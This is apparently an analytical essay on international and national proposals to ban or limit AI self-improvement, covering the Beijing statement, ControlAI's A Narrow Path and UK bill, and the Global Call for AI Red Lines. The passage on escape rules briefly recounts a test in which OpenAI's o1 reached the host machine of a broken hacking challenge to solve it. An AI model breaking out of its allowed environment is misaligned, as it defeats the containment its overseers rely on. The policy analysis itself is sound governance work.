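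Later Western texts took up the idea of red lines more readily than the rule on self-improvement. The World Economic Forum's expert council cited the Beijing statement in 2025 but kept only the part on copying. Futurism called the Venice statement relatively vague about the exact risks it was meant to prevent. That criticism is fair on self-improvement, because a reader of the Venice text has to look up the Beijing one to learn that the subject is covered. When Noema reprinted the Venice recommendations, it inserted a description of the Beijing red lines in brackets.

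In China, the scientists had access to senior people. Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped found the dialogues, said at Venice that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a reference for policies and regulations, but he did not name a policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives a more cautious account of such influence, tracing the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, to years of work by policy entrepreneurs. That work began with the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s and grew as senior figures joined international discussions.

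Speakers have since raised the danger in official settings in China. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the engineer Zheng Nanning said that AI was already showing a capacity for self-improvement. He warned that once it controlled its own training, it could develop beyond what people could predict or control. Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI that April, as Concordia AI notes. Premier Li Qiang told the same conference that people should always control AI. But the conference's action plan on AI governance does not seem to have adopted the Beijing rule. Concordia AI's list of the plan's safety measures includes risk testing, information sharing and research funding, but nothing on self-improvement.

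Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that independent checks could make trust between countries depend less on goodwill, but expects disagreement over where to draw red lines to continue even with better verification.

The closest Chinese counterpart to the Beijing rule is a technical framework for developers, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for several dangers. It treats "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D" and self-replication as separate dangers, whereas the Beijing statement covered both in one sentence. An accompanying report describes tests of 18 leading models for signs that they had reached the warning levels or crossed the red lines.

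## A Narrow Path: forbidding trained AI systems from improving AI

In October 2024, seven months after the Beijing meeting, the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. One of its first measures would ban AI systems from improving other AI systems. The Beijing rule let a system improve itself if people approved and assisted, but ControlAI's rule, as the group's founder Andrea Miotti explains it, has no exception for approval. ControlAI therefore needed another way to avoid outlawing ordinary software.

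### Twenty years without superintelligence

A Narrow Path proposes three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions to prevent the development of AI that people cannot control. The authors expect these measures to hold off superintelligence for 20 years if countries carry them out correctly. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions so that rivalry between states or a rogue developer does not undo the national rules. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists learn to measure and predict what an AI system will be able to do, and use that knowledge to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

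Miotti explained the 20-year figure in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He called it a "forcing function" because a definite number made the authors ask whether their measures would last that long. He also thought governments would need about 20 years to build the institutions and the science. The plan estimates that superintelligence could arrive in three to 15 years. The low figure draws on a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the high one allows for the possibility that larger training runs stop producing gains and progress depends on better algorithms. Other AI development would continue during the 20 years, and Miotti expected it to automate most labour even without superintelligence.

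The introduction to *A Narrow Path* is less careful. A commenter on LessWrong, the online forum where the plan's summary was posted, checked the introduction's claims against their footnotes and judged about half of them accurate. For example, to show that people can create AI to rival humanity, the introduction cited a magazine article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test. The commenter found better support for the claim that scientists, company heads and political leaders acknowledge the danger. These faults weaken the plan's case for urgency more than its case for banning self-improvement, which rests on how the plan's safeguards depend on one another.

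### Why the other safeguards depend on the ban

Besides banning AI from improving AI, Phase 0 would prohibit systems that can break out of the computer environment meant to confine them, as well as "unbounded" systems, whose abilities the developer cannot state in advance. Miotti gives AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an example of a bounded system, because its developers can be fairly sure it will do nothing else. Developers of large models would also need a licence.

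Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the ban on self-improvement was necessary for the rest. He argued that if AI systems can improve themselves, or people can use them to improve other systems, AI can easily outgrow any limits a government has set, which would "nullify" the government's defences.

The licences show how this could happen. They apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, on the assumption that more compute makes a model more capable. Miotti accepts that compute is only a proxy, since better algorithms also raise performance. His example is the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against its training data and let developers build much better models with the same compute. An AI system that made a series of such discoveries could make a model below the threshold as capable as the models that the licences were meant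 to cover.

"Nullify" is too strong, however. A cap on the number of chips in a data centre would still limit how many copies of an improved model could run there. The plan also has a second test for models that get round the compute threshold. Regulators would compare AI systems with remote workers on the same tasks, and a model that did better than the workers would count as having crossed the threshold. Human researchers discover better algorithms too, so the threshold would become less effective over time even under a perfect ban. The ban would slow this down, because people would have to do the work, at a pace regulators might be able to follow.

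Miotti gives the same reason for the rule against breaking out: a jail cell is useless if the prisoner can open it. He points to a test in which OpenAI gave its o1 model a broken hacking challenge. The model gained access to the virtual machine hosting the challenge, started a new copy of the challenge and solved that. It had crossed one boundary but stayed inside the others. The two rules support each other, because a system that could leave its environment could do the forbidden research elsewhere.

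### What a found system is

The scope of a ban on "AIs improving AIs" depends on what counts as an AI, and people use the word for chess programs and fraud filters as well as chatbots. *A Narrow Path* therefore coins the term "found system" for AI that developers find "via mathematical optimization" instead of writing it.

A language model is a found system, a kind that Miotti describes as "grown". Engineers write the training program, which finds the model's weights by gradient descent, shifting each one slightly in the direction that reduces the model's errors. No one chose the final weights or can tell from them what the model will do.

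The term refers specifically to these systems because people cannot yet understand them well or predict their limits. A person can usually work out what a handwritten program does by reading it. Miotti argued that if one of these systems improved the next at machine speed, people would have very little chance of keeping up.

Under the rule, a found system may not improve another found system. People may still improve found systems, and handwritten code may optimise other handwritten code. Presumably handwritten code may also improve a found system, because otherwise the training program would be illegal.

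The definition has no minimum size or ability. A small classifier that removes badly written pages from a language model's training data is a found system, so using it breaks the rule if a cleaner dataset counts as an improvement. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of making chatbots helpful, raises the same problem because developers usually train a second model to imitate people's ratings and use it to score the chatbot's answers during training. In the interview Miotti criticised this technique as too weak to control superintelligence but did not ask for it to be illegal. A drafter would have to exempt the technique or set a minimum size or ability for the improving system.

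Code written by a language model is harder to classify, because it is neither written by a person nor a set of numbers found by gradient descent. AI now writes much of the leading companies' code, so this is no longer a marginal case.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief on British policy from early 2025, states the rule differently, forbidding AI systems to build or upgrade one another, "particularly those not directly written by humans". That phrase could cover a machine-written program as well as a trained model. The word "particularly" also gives found systems priority without limiting the ban to them. Read literally, the sentence forbids any AI system from improving any other, which is the breadth that the term "found systems" was coined to avoid.

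The brief also describes the ban inconsistently. Its summary of the regulator's powers mentions only "autonomous self-improvement", while the detailed list forbids AI systems from improving other AI systems at all. The two versions conflict if an engineer uses a coding assistant to write code for the next model and checks every line. The detailed list would forbid this because the assistant is helping to improve an AI system, but the summary's wording would not cover it because the assistant is not autonomous.

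### From GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the cases at the edge

Miotti's clear example of what he wants to prevent is GPT-4 "considerably" helping to develop GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model. He considers an AI system that transcribes a meeting harmless, even if the participants are discussing AI development. He also told the Future of Life Institute that the policy does not cover using AI to design chips.

The exemption for chips fits badly with the purpose of the ban. Faster chips let a company train a more capable model in the same time, so an AI system that designs them also helps build better AI. One possible defence is that new chips take a long time to manufacture and install, so governments would have more warning than with a software change. Miotti did not offer this defence, and ControlAI's 2026 bill covers chip design.

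The interviewer raised a more common case, in which an OpenAI researcher asks a language model for code and uses it to improve the company's systems. Miotti gave no definite answer, saying that such uses lie on a spectrum and become more dangerous as companies delegate more of the work to machines they do not understand. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic already said their current models were speeding up the engineers who built the next ones. He wanted companies to have protocols against full recursive self-improvement and to teach their staff that it was dangerous. He said "we have courts" for the edge cases.

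But asking AI for code was the main way researchers used it in AI research when Miotti spoke, so it is hardly an edge case. Whether the rule allows it depends on "considerably", which could refer to the share of code AI writes, the time saved or the importance of one idea. Every leading company now breaks the rule if the share of code is the measure, but few may break it if each contribution has to be considerable in itself. For example, Claude's quick diagnosis of the training fault at Anthropic saved little time compared with a run lasting months, but a company might get hundreds of such savings in a year.

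Courts are also slow to settle the question. They usually rule after the event, and a company could train several more models before an appeal ends. Judges may be reluctant to punish a company that could not have known where the line was. A regulator could publish worked examples in advance and revise them as the technology changed, which would suit a plan aimed at prevention.

The GPT-4 example resolves one problem that the Beijing statement left open. ControlAI's rule bans an activity, so a company may own and sell a model that programs very well, as long as nobody uses it to build the next one. The brief lists the rule under "dangerous AI capabilities", but the rule's wording concerns what systems do. The rule against breaking out is closer to a capability ban. If a developer finds that a model can escape, Miotti wants them to remove or constrain that ability, and to give up the model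 if they can do neither.

### Licences, regulators and an international agency

In Britain, ControlAI proposed turning the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, into a regulator with the power to license developers. The brief describes three licences:

- A developer needs a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The application must include a plan for reducing the risks and a procedure for shutting the system down.
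- A cloud company or data centre needs a compute licence if its machines can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second. It has to track its hardware and check who its customers are.
- A company that builds an application on a licensed model needs an application licence, which the regulator grants automatically unless the changes make the model significantly more capable.

Under the first two thresholds, a data centre just below the limit for a compute licence would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, at full speed to complete a training run that required a licence. Miotti wants a similar margin in the international rules, which would cap the computing power of each data centre so that a country or company that decided to cheat would need years to train a much larger model.

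The licences help less with the ban on AI improving AI. The brief applies its prohibitions even to models below the thresholds, which makes sense because a small model can still write a training script. But the developers of those models need no training licence, so the regulator might learn of a breach only from an informer. A commenter on *A Narrow Path* considered this the main weakness of the whole plan, arguing that regulators cannot easily block better algorithms by monitoring large data centres. The application licence comes closest to checking self-improvement, since it covers changes to a finished model. But its test is how much more capable the model has become, which doesn't show whether a person or an AI made the changes.

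The plan would let national regulators stop a training run or a whole project, revoke a licence permanently, dismiss teams and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. The plan calls for these regulators to be independent of politicians, which a later red-team study described as unrealistic in China. Such heavy penalties make the vagueness of "considerably" a bigger problem, because a regulator would hesitate to dissolve a large company over how much a coding assistant had contributed.

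In an emergency, the compute provider or the developer would have to shut the model down. Another LessWrong commenter feared they would delay because a shutdown would cost them money, and suggested giving the regulator the off switch. Companies could then sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. The commenter later concluded that the plan was probably to do something similar, with controls built into the chips, and that shutdown by the companies was a stopgap.

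For Phase 1, Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that he wanted an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors how states use nuclear material. It would track stocks of computing power and check that each member country licensed its developers and enforced the safety conditions. A joint laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, would do research too risky for private companies and share the results with member countries once it had proved them safe. The shared results would give countries that feared falling behind a reason to join.

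Miotti's comparison with nuclear material rests on advanced AI's need for large, expensive machines from a small number of suppliers. That need is a good basis for limiting the size of training runs but a much weaker one for banning AI from improving AI, because the number of chips in a data centre is the same whether people or an AI system designed the model training on them.

### The argument on LessWrong

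The most direct criticism of the ban came from a commenter who thought it was not worth including in *A Narrow Path*. The commenter argued that the ban would address few dangers that the other conditions missed, and would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. The commenter preferred a plan with the other three conditions and a lower "safety tax", the burden that making AI safer places on developers and users, and wanted more of the policy to respond to dangers as they appeared.

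The authors asked in reply whether the commenter still found the condition too onerous after reading the Phase 0 policy, which defines found systems. They wrote that this definition limited the ban to "a very small subset of all AI activities" and left most innocuous software untouched. Another commenter answered that nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, run on weights found by methods such as gradient descent, and that the ban was "still fairly onerous" if the term covered them all.

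The second commenter is right about the term but overlooks the rest of the rule, which restricts found systems only when they improve other found systems. The rule would still let a hospital use ChatGPT to draft letters to patients. Most uses of AI are like this, so A Narrow Path can fairly describe the forbidden activities as a small subset.

The ban would be more disruptive than the size of the subset suggests, because it falls on the companies that build the most capable models and on the work that improves their products. These companies would have to give up tools that their engineers use every day, or prove that the tools did not help considerably. Their customers would notice new models arriving more slowly. The definition of found systems does little to answer the first commenter's worry about popularity, since it exempts makers of ordinary software who had no strong reason to oppose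 the ban.

The critics therefore have the stronger argument about the ban's burden. *A Narrow Path* could have avoided being either too strict or too weak by stating how much a model may help improve AI, but the word "considerably" leaves this open. The problem has become worse since 2024, because a strict reading would now interrupt routine work at every leading AI company.

The complaint that the ban adds little to the other conditions is less convincing. The compute threshold fails if algorithms improve fast enough, and the comparison with remote workers applies only after someone has built the model, while a ban on AI-led research applies earlier. The commenter's preference for reactive policy also assumes that governments will have time to react, which supporters of the ban doubt.

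### From AIs improving AIs to automated research

ControlAI still includes the ban in its proposals for national law but gives it less prominence in its treaty campaign. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI's programme for persuading lawmakers country by country, lists "automated AI research" among the precursors of superintelligence that governments should prohibit. The new phrase is narrower than "AIs improving AIs" because it does not cover a researcher who gets a few lines of code from a chatbot.

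Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, complained that AI companies were "cutting humans out of the process of AI development". But the treaty he proposed would prohibit superintelligence itself and would not separately ban AI from improving AI. Countries would monitor one another through data centres and the chip supply chain, and could use sanctions or export controls against anyone outside the group who tried to build superintelligence. He warned that within a few years, better algorithms and chips might make monitoring impossible. This is also a reason to keep the separate ban, because AI systems that do AI research would probably make that happen sooner.

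A British bill contains a much altered version of the ban. ControlAI wrote the text with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026. The draft that ControlAI had published by May, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines automated AI research as the "objective" of having AI systems do a substantial part of such research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage.

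The bill reverses Miotti's answers on two of his 2024 cases. It would let GPT-4 give considerable help with GPT-5, as long as a person approved each stage beforehand. The 2024 plan did not restrict chip design, but the bill lists it as a research activity, so a company could not hand it over to an autonomous AI system.

The bill also drops the term "found system". It defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. This still covers trained models, but because of how they behave rather than how developers made them. The autonomy condition also excludes the small classifier that cleans training data, because it has no influence over the research agenda.

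By making human approval the test, ControlAI has moved closer to the Beijing statement, though the bill does not require the person to assist. How much human review the bill requires depends on what counts as a "material stage". If a week of experiments is one stage, a manager could approve hundreds of experiments with one signature, but if each new design is a stage, the company would need people to review its AI system's work continually.

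Under the bill, an individual who breaks the rule could go to prison for life, and a company could have to pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A Home Secretary with reasonable grounds to suspect an offence could authorise inspectors to enter business premises and test an AI system without the company watching. The bill also protects whistleblowers, who may be the best source of evidence because a company's engineers know whether the approvals were genuine.

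The May draft defines automated research as an "objective" but makes it an offence to engage in "activities falling within the description" of one, a flaw that a defence lawyer could use. A court would have to decide whether the offence covered routine work on a coding model or only a deliberate programme to automate research.

Sobel's bill will probably not become law. It is a private member's bill, meaning the government does not sponsor it, and such bills very rarely pass, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that the bill might not deliver an international agreement on its own, but would force the government to reckon with the threat.

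The May draft would also require ministers to seek a treaty. ControlAI wants the treaty to prohibit superintelligence worldwide, but asks only for "monitoring and restriction" of automated AI research and the other precursors. A country could therefore join the treaty and still allow some research that would be a crime in Britain.

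## The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines: self-improvement as an example

On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people urged governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Their statement, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, does not mention self-improvement, but the organisers published a list of possible red lines alongside it, one of which adapts the Beijing rule.

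### The launch and the signatories

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call at a UN 80th-anniversary meeting. According to Global Call for AI Red Lines' launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI organised the call with 20 partner organisations. Yoshua Bengio presented it to the UN Security Council the same week.

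At the launch, the organisers counted more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations. The individuals included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By July 2026 the campaign's website listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations. Many signatories work outside AI, such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos.

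Senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the call, though nobody from the three companies had signed the Beijing statement. They include Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer; and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) also mentions scientists at Microsoft. Their employers did not sign, but the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, signed as an organisation.

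These signatures are weak evidence of what the companies would accept on self-improvement. A year after the launch, OpenAI announced its automated research intern, and the text Pachocki had signed did not prohibit it.

### A call that names no red line

The signatories warn that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities and that people will find it harder and harder to keep meaningful control. They ask governments for "clear and verifiable red lines" with "robust enforcement mechanisms", but leave the choice of red lines open. In its website's FAQ, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* states that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". Scientists and diplomats would have to define them together. The organisers caution that the FAQ answers may not reflect every signatory's views.

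A drafter therefore cannot cite the call's 300 signatures as support for a ban on self-improvement. Signatories such as Stiglitz and Harari may favour such a ban, but the text they signed does not call for one.

The organisers wanted the broadest possible coalition. When they posted the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on LessWrong, a reader was disappointed that it did not mention human extinction. The organisers replied that mentioning extinction would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead, because early conversations with signatories suggested that policymakers found this more concrete. A fixed list of prohibitions would probably have deterred some signatories too.

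The organisers describe red lines as the lowest common denominator that states can agree on. CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, told reporters that countries still divided over how to use AI should at least agree on "what AI must never do". A ban on self-improvement fits that description poorly, because the countries with the leading AI companies also have the most to gain from automated research.

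### The example and its Beijing source

Under the heading "Autonomous self-replication", the organisers suggest prohibiting the development and deployment of AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves ...". They credit the idea to a consensus of high-level Chinese and US scientists (the Beijing statement), but changed most of its wording.

| | IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 |
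|---|---|---|
| Heading | Autonomous replication or improvement | Autonomous self-replication |
| What is forbidden | An AI system being "able to" do it | "Development and deployment" of a system "capable of" it |
| How much improvement | Any | "Significantly improving" |
| What people must do | "Approval and assistance" | "Authorization" |
| Building new AI systems | Covered, if their abilities are similar or greater | Not mentioned |

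The heading no longer includes improvement, so a reader can easily miss that the example covers it. The Verge's report on the launch, *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm*, gave self-replication as an example of a red line and did not mention self-improvement.

The words "development and deployment" make it clearer that a developer or deployer would answer for a breach, whereas the Beijing rule only describes a system that should not exist. The example also covers a model that a company develops for its own research and never deploys. But a breach still depends on what the system can do, so a company might learn only after training that it had broken the ban. If it then kept the weights but stopped using them, it would be neither developing nor deploying the model, so a drafter who wanted the model destroyed would have to forbid possession as well. Writing "or" instead of "and"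 would also prevent a defendant from arguing that the prohibition applies only to someone who does both.

The organisers added "significantly", which exempts trivial cases, such as a self-adjusting recommendation system, that the Beijing rule covers if read literally. But they didn't specify how much improvement is significant or over what period. A system might make fifty small upgrades to itself in a month without ever making a significant one. Andrea Miotti used a similar word, "considerably", in his account of *A Narrow Path* to describe how much an AI system contributes to the work. The organisers' word describes how much the system improves, so an AI system that ran an entire research project by itself and gained one percentage point would probably stay within their limit.

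Replacing "approval and assistance" with "authorization" removes the need for anyone to take part in the research. A system that doesn't need human help could improve itself without permission unless something stopped it. Read literally, the example forbids any system capable of doing this, so written authorisation would not be enough. The developer would need controls that block access to the weights and chips until a person authorises the work. On a looser reading, the example forbids only unauthorised projects, and written authorisation would be enough. The organisers do not specify who may authorise the work.

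The example's main weakness is that it covers only systems that improve "themselves", although an improved AI system is usually a new model. If a company's model designed and trained a more capable successor, the company could argue that the model had neither copied nor improved itself. If that argument succeeded, the rule would ban a model from retraining its own weights but not from building a successor, which is the most likely route to an intelligence explosion. A court could interpret "themselves" to include a successor, but courts tend to read prohibitions narrowly when the penalties are severe.

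The omission may have been an accident of shortening. The organisers have since expanded other parts of the list, adding examples on children's safety and mass persuasion and describing in detail which cyberattacks they mean, but they left the wording on self-replication unchanged. Elsewhere in the same answers, they summarise the Beijing statement as restricting systems that can "autonomously replicate or evolve without human oversight". Oversight is a weaker condition than authorisation, because a person can watch a process without being able to refuse it.

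A LessWrong commenter thought the example was still too broad and could outlaw evolutionary algorithms, which copy and vary candidate solutions to find a good one. Another replied that copying inside such a program is nothing like releasing software that spreads across the internet. The exception also covers this case, since the person who starts the program has authorised the copying.

### Prohibited uses and prohibited behaviours

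The campaign lists red lines on uses, which limit what people may do with AI, and red lines on behaviours, which limit what AI systems themselves may do. The first group includes letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the organisers put self-replication in the second.

The distinction between uses and behaviours affects when a regulator acts. In the World Economic Forum article, Stuart Russell and his fellow council members explain that regulators usually enforce rules on uses, like other limits on human conduct, with penalties after a violation. For behaviours, regulators can also set design requirements and demand evidence of safety before anyone deploys a system. The council wanted these requirements to be strict enough that a developer could not meet them with a simple output filter. It also recommended automatic shutdown in case the evidence turned out to be wrong.

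Self-improvement fits poorly among the behavioural red lines. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's site, defines a behavioural red line as one that a system must not cross even when explicitly instructed to. A system that helps an unauthorised user make a biological weapon crosses such a line whatever the user asked for, but a system that improves itself on instruction does not under the campaign's example, because the instruction can count as authorisation. The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", yet their example permits self-improvement whenever a person agrees to it, which makes it closer to a licensing rule.

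The OECD site's essay also proposes a way to make a vague red line precise. Policymakers first describe a case that is definitely acceptable and one that is definitely unacceptable, then work through examples in between until little doubt remains. For self-improvement, the acceptable case might be a spam filter that adjusts to new messages, and the unacceptable one a model that secretly retrains itself on rented chips. Most of what AI companies do falls between the two. For example, a model may propose hundreds of changes to the training software, and engineers accept nearly all of them.

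### Why the list does not include superintelligence

On LessWrong, a commenter asked the organisers whether superintelligence should be the most important red line. The commenter argued that separate bans on weapons or self-replication might not hold back an AI system that surpassed people as far as people surpass animals. The organisers answered that they also wanted a red line on the systems that would come before superintelligence, "and this is why we have a red line on self-improvement".

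This is the clearest reason they have given for the example, and it is sound, because a ban that applies only once superintelligence exists would come too late. But the reason is hard to reconcile with the campaign's position that it endorses no specific red line. It also holds only if the rule covers AI systems that build their successors, and the published wording does not clearly cover them.

The commenter then asked how the red line would work in practice, given that laboratories already use AI to write code, help design hardware and evaluate models. If the rule covered only fully autonomous work, a company could comply by having a person approve whatever the AI proposed, which might hardly slow an intelligence explosion. A rule based on the degree of autonomy would need a way to measure autonomy, and might still only delay superintelligence. The commenter suggested setting the red line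 at a level of ability instead, measured by how well AI agents perform long tasks such as running a small business.

With such a test, inspectors would not need to find out who did the research. It might be a poor warning, though, because a model could be mediocre at running a business and excellent at AI research. Using the test as a red line would also forbid a skill that companies want to sell.

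The commenter had also asked whether the organisers left superintelligence out to win signatures. The organisers' explanation for omitting extinction suggests that this was part of the reason. Russell spoke more freely at the launch briefing, telling reporters that companies could comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work). He compared them to the builders of nuclear plants, who waited until they had some idea how to prevent explosions. Such a rule would go well beyond anything on the campaign's list.

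### Enforcement and the deadline

The organisers expect enforcement at three levels. An international treaty would set common rules, so that companies could not escape them by moving to a laxer country. Each government would put the treaty into national law and create a regulator to license advanced AI systems, require safety audits and impose severe penalties. An independent body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would write standard audit procedures and check AI systems from any company or country. The organisers suggest that the existing network of national AI safety institutes could help with this.

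The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign wants binding rules because it does not trust voluntary ones. It cites company safety frameworks as early red lines, but points out that nothing prevents a company from setting its limits too high or setting none. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told reporters that the world would eventually need an independent institution "with teeth".

An inspector checking the self-improvement example would have to determine whether a system could improve itself significantly and whether it could do so without authorisation. Whether it could act without authorisation depends on the company's internal access controls and records. The organisers do not say whose authorisation counts, so the inspector would not know whose approval to look for.

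The campaign's historical precedents also show how much a ban depends on inspection. A LessWrong commenter objected to the campaign citing the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because its verification is weak and the Soviet Union violated it. The organisers replied that they knew of this problem and had asked for enforcement and verification because of it. They later added the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. That convention is a better precedent for inspection in general than for this red line, because an improvement to an AI system may be only a few changed lines of code, which are harder to find than shells that inspectors can count and destroy.

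The signatories asked for an agreement to be in operation, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. Under the organisers' own timetable, governments would only be starting to negotiate a treaty by then. The organisers hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would produce a fuller list in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them.

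### What the workshops agreed on

In the six months after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries and spoke with diplomats from more than twenty. They report that the same six areas of risk, which did not include self-improvement, came up every time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety.

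The organisers had already published a list of examples that included most of the six areas, so they overstate the case when they write that the areas emerged independently at each workshop. Participants also agreed on subjects, which is much easier than agreeing on rules. Almost anyone can agree that loss of control is unacceptable without accepting a limit on how companies do research.

The fullest public record comes from the Athens Roundtable, held in London on 4 December 2025. In a closed session, 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff of national AI safety institutes and frontier AI companies, discussed which risks were unacceptable. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* places recursive self-improvement under loss of control. Participants worried about companies using AI to automate their research, and about systems that change their own weights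 while running. If AI systems' abilities grew faster than people could check them, there might be no time for the safety cases that regulators demand in industries such as aviation.

The red line the participants discussed was much more specific than the campaign's example. It would ban AI systems from updating their own weights in real time and from "online learning", which means continuing to learn from new data while in use. An inspector could easily check for a breach by comparing a model's weights before and after a period of use. But the ban would also cover many harmless systems that adapt to their users. It would not cover the automated research that had worried the participants, such as a model designing its successor, because the successor's weights change in an ordinary training run.

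According to The Future Society, the red lines in the record gathered notable support but not full consensus. Participants spoke without attribution, so people who were not there cannot tell whether the company staff were in favour.

The experts also warned that any limit will look arbitrary, because self-improvement is continuous and has already begun. Governments and companies, they said, might claim that superficial human oversight is enough, arguing that their country has to win the AI race. The experts thought any universal red line on self-improvement would require coordination between the United States and China, which would be hard to get. They wanted regulators to start by holding companies to their own published safety policies, and to prepare restrictions that would apply automatically when a system reached certain abilities, which nobody has yet defined.

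The participants departed from the call itself on how to proceed. They broadly agreed that governments should not wait for an ambitious treaty, and should instead build red lines into public purchasing, financing and rules for particular industries. This is more realistic, but it suits self-improvement badly, because a government's refusal to buy a dangerous product does not restrain a company that uses its best model only for its own research.

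### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The international red lines that governments have accepted mostly concern how AI is used. In 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, but neither this agreement nor the UNESCO recommendation covers AI research.

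The UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 did not produce the breakthrough the campaign had hoped for. Johnson reports in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* that Secretary-General António Guterres called for worldwide controls on AI in his opening speech and concentrated on child safety, human rights and access for poorer countries. The next session is in May 2027. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, later backed common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

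In September 2026, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore but not the United States or China, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement names no red line. Crossing one of its thresholds would lead to a meeting of states, whereas crossing a red line is forbidden.

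President Trump told the General Assembly that month that the United States would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. That makes a treaty that includes the United States unlikely for now.

Governments and companies made some promises in November. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and promised mechanisms for shutting AI systems down. This comes close to another of the campaign's examples, a ban on systems that people could not immediately turn off. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA still found the Paris Call too weak. *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) notes that the signatories also pledged to test the most powerful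 models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. That deadline would fall in November 2027, almost a year after the campaign's. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the summit's own call to action urges more investment in AI for poorer countries.

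By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the signatories wanted or adopted any international red line on self-improvement. The G20 summit in Miami, one of the meetings the London experts had hoped to use, was still to come on 14 and 15 December. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), CeSIA and The Future Society had gone beyond treating self-improvement as an example and asked governments to limit it directly.

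## The 2026 statements that ask for limits on recursive self-improvement

When the Beijing scientists called in 2024 for a ban on AI that could improve itself without human approval and assistance, AI mostly helped researchers with pieces of code. By late 2026 it was doing far more, though people still approved and assisted. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, which disclosed that Claude was writing over 90% of its own code. Several groups now ask governments or companies to "limit" recursive self-improvement, but "limit" can mean several things.

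### Forbidding, capping, slowing and disclosing

Suppose a company's AI agents run research projects and people review the results. A rule could affect this work in four ways.

- A ban stops the work, or allows it only with whatever approval the text requires. An inspector needs to find just one forbidden project to prove a breach.
- A cap lets the work continue up to a set level, such as AI doing half of the company's research. The inspector has to measure that level, so everyone needs to agree on a measure.
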